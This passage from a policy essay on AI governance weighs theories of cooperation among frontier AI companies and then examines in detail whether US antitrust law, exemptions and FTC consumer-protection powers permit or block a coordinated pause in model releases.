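| Anthropic publishes its loss curve, December | Some secrecy | It followed OpenAI |

Every delay was unilateral, and companies matched each other only in what they disclosed. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Not all rivals agreed, so Anthropic never had to act on the pledge.

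Keohane's theory explains the matching disclosures well. Companies that expected to keep dealing with each other reciprocated, starting with the information that any later bargain would require. Kydd's theory also implies that a company planning to exploit its rivals would have been less willing to admit evaluators or publish its figures. If these theories are right, the next step should be a small joint delay, perhaps one that METR checks at both companies. The exchange was only weeks old in early December, so the absence of such a delay is not yet strong evidence against them.

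The accord looks more like what Downs and colleagues would expect, because six rivals signed it quickly and it required little that would hurt any of them. Anthropic, for example, had already promised embedded evaluators when it signed. The unilateral delays are harder to fit into the sceptics' account, because companies gave up time without the threat of a penalty. But a company that sets its own delay can end it whenever a rival gets too close, so it has not taken the risk that makes deep agreements difficult.

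Pachocki and Kaplan signed the same statement in July and exchanged figures a few months later, which theorists of socialisation could cite in support of their view. Researchers at competing companies evidently share a vocabulary and many of the same fears, but the Frontier Model Forum had no visible part in this. Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, and the researchers may have reached similar views by watching the same models improve.

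The theory that forums need an outside authority best explains what the joint promises contained. The companies went two months without setting dates for the accord, then set them when they met the government's task force. That task force works for a president who wanted better controls but no slowdown, which is what the companies promised. Amodei did not think voluntary action would be enough either. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, he called for a law barring companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

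## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to hold back

AI companies did not delay any models together in 2026, possibly in part because agreeing to do so might have been illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less, and a joint promise to release models later looks a lot like such an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and rival executives' messages of support as acceptance.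 The case was still before a San Francisco judge in mid-November.

The claim looks hard to prove from the public record, since none of the executives who endorsed the essay announced a limit on their own company's progress. But if a few supportive posts can lead to a lawsuit, a signed agreement to wait eight weeks would be much easier to challenge in court.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints.

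Suppose two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves so that the price of bread rises. A court would condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good, because agreements to limit output are so likely to harm customers. Lawyers call such agreements illegal per se. If the bakeries instead shared a delivery van, a court would apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits against any harm to competition.

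Two developers that agree to hold back their models are limiting output, at least in form. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Lawfare, 2026), Nicholas Felstead warns that a court might therefore condemn a joint pause per se. Even under the rule of reason, the court might not count safety as a benefit. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale, though a company would have to spend years in court to find out.

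The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a court decided that a joint delay had cost each of 20 million subscribers $5, the damages would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation of a safety framework. A company might therefore risk losing much more money by agreeing with its rivals to delay than by violating its own safety framework.

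This risk also makes cooperation harder in the repeated game described earlier. Suppose each developer expects to lose 1 point to legal costs in every round when they delay together. Waiting together then brings 2 points instead of 3, and the discount factor needed to keep the promise rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the expected loss is 2 points, waiting together is worth no more than releasing together, so even very patient developers have no reason to wait.

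### From shared warnings to a joint pause

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's work carries little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for AI. A warning about a jailbreak does not reveal prices or release dates to a rival. However, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief declined to comment specifically when asked about the joint effort against distillation, but said the department monitored such matters in AI.

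Common testing standards carry a moderate legal risk. Each company can still choose its own release date, and a court would normally weigh the benefits, but a standard can keep competitors out. If six large developers agreed that every model needed $50 million of testing, a start-up might be unable to sell a safe one. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors can release their models.

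The risk rises when companies discuss release dates, spending on training or the abilities of unreleased models, since rivals could use this information to compete less. The forum's agreement covers "capabilities of concern", so some of the warnings it allows may come close to sharing such information. A joint pause is riskier because the companies would no longer decide separately when to release. According to Legal 500, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests lawful but thinks a pact to slow innovation comes close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits.

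### Four ways to arrange a pause

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that whenever a model failed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop training and deploying it. Other developers would hear of the failure and stop work on similar models until somebody had investigated and put safeguards in place.

They described four versions of this scheme, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assessed them under US law. The legality of each version depends mainly on whether competitors have made an agreement.

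| Version | Is there an agreement among competitors? | Who can make a developer pause? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | No | Nobody | Low |
| Agreement among developers | Yes | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | High |
| Shared auditor | Arguably, through their separate contracts with the auditor | The auditor, under those contracts | Uncertain |
| Legal duty | No | A regulator | None |

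In the version that relies on public pressure, each developer publishes its test results and decides alone whether to stop. It may also watch its rivals and wait for as long as they do. Felstead notes that US courts do not treat such tacit coordination as an illegal agreement, so waiting until a rival releases early is probably lawful if the developers have not agreed to do it. But Alaga and Schuett liked this version least, because nothing reliably makes a developer pause.

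An agreement among developers would set penalties for those that did not pause. But courts might not enforce the penalties if the agreement broke antitrust law, because they generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. Alaga and Schuett also suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. They thought separate agreements between each company and the forum might avoid the antitrust problem, but said they were not antitrust experts.

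Felstead is less confident about a similar arrangement, in which each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor. One company's failed test would still stop another company's work, much as if the two had agreed directly. The best defence may be an analogy with sport. The Supreme Court accepts that teams must agree on some rules, because without them there would be no games to sell. The analogy seems weak for AI, since developers already sell models without a joint pause.

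A legal duty to pause would remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A legal duty would also replace the voluntary promise with enforcement.

The law therefore discourages much of what a forum could add. Felstead points out that firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors all make a pause more effective, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to commit to pausing independently, without discussing it with each other, and not to retaliate against companies that stay out. Ostrom's players did well by making explicit promises and scolding cheats, which is nearly the opposite of this advice.

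### Protections and proposed exemptions

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives companies some protection when they do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Two developers that signed a contract to design jailbreak tests would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a pause.

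In October 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight likewise concluded that the Act offers "only partial protection". It said a court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much more favorably than a promise to slow down collectively. But the research promise leaves every company free to release early.

Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and follow a transparent, reviewable process. He also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, modeled on a cybersecurity exemption that Congress created in 2015, that would exempt companies when they exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill would clearly cover a warning about a jailbreak, but it might not cover a promise to delay a model, which is not obviously information or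 assistance.

The Defense Production Act is another possible tool. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. An agreement among AI developers would need approval from the president, who has called fear of AI a hoax.

Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reported that no new laws had passed by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

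Official guidance was also missing for much of the year. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines in February 2026, but aicentral reported in July that they had not yet done so. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said the department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

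A developer can also ask the department for a business review letter about a specific plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, reply that it will sue, or decline to say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intentions, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many thought that letters or other guidance would help.

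Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. But it allows some agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are necessary. The EU also exempts some kinds of joint research in advance. Developers in Europe would therefore have a more explicit legal basis for defending cooperation, but these exemptions suit companies that innovate together better than those that agree to slow down.

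### The case against an exemption

A joint pause could be profitable. Suppose two developers each save $500 million on computing by postponing their next models. Because both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and their customers keep paying for older models. Outsiders might be unable to distinguish this from a pause for safety.

Companies could also use safety as an excuse to divide the market or fix prices. In Felstead's example, two developers agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, supposedly to avoid duplicating work. They might also agree on a minimum price for their safest models, to pay for more research. Both agreements would probably be illegal per se, and a broad exemption for safety could make them harder to stop. Alaga and Schuett recognized a similar danger in their own scheme, since a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold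 back its rivals.

Critics suspect the AI companies of such motives. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many safety fears are genuine but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

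The plaintiffs in California accept that a company may slow down alone or ask the government for rules, and object only to rivals acting together, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Their position would protect the public from a cartel, but it would leave developers in the original dilemma until the government acted.

These objections are strongest against a broad exemption. A pause with a published trigger, a fixed end date and an outside evaluator would be harder to abuse, because others could see whether a real danger had caused it.

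### How much the law explains

Antitrust law permits most of the contact that requires little of forum members, but it makes a joint delay, which would require the most of them, legally risky. The lack of a joint delay is therefore weaker evidence against forums than it first appears, because members might have trusted each other enough to wait but followed their lawyers' advice not to promise it. Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, and Anthropic had been asking for clearer guidance since 2024.

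But legal risk is probably not the whole explanation. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting to work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 17 September Woodward said any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting, but none had asked for one. By 7 October companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. The forum was then more than three years old, which suggests that a joint pause had not been an urgent aim for most of that time, although a company might also have avoided approaching the government for fear of inviting an investigation.

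Antitrust law is an even worse explanation for failures that did not involve a joint promise. OpenAI could have warned its rivals in May, with little antitrust risk, that its models had reached the internet. Anthropic's old promise to pause on its own was also lawful, and the company withdrew it in February.

Forums would face a better test if the authorities approved a specific, limited pause, because members who refused to agree to it could no longer blame antitrust law.

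### Broken promises as consumer deception

The FTC might be able to enforce some safety promises without an agreement between rivals. Alaga and Schuett suggested that regulators could use existing powers to press for a pause, and noted that the FTC was already investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If a developer told customers that it tested every model for eight weeks and then released one after three weeks, the FTC could argue that it had deceived them.

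The agency has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. A developer might therefore make one early release without being fined, and that release could decide the race.

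The promise would also have to be public, specific and important to customers. A private promise to rivals does not mislead customers, and a statement that a company "will aim" to do something is hard to prove false. A company might also argue that its promise did not apply, as in the dispute over whether Google's experimental Gemini model counted as a release. Customers who bought a model because of its testing would have a good complaint, but most of the people a disaster might harm would not be customers.

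A company can also avoid deception by openly changing its policy before it releases the model. It could make its promise more reliable by committing to give six months' notice before weakening the policy. If the FTC could hold the company to that notice period, rivals would have time to respond before it gained anything by releasing early.
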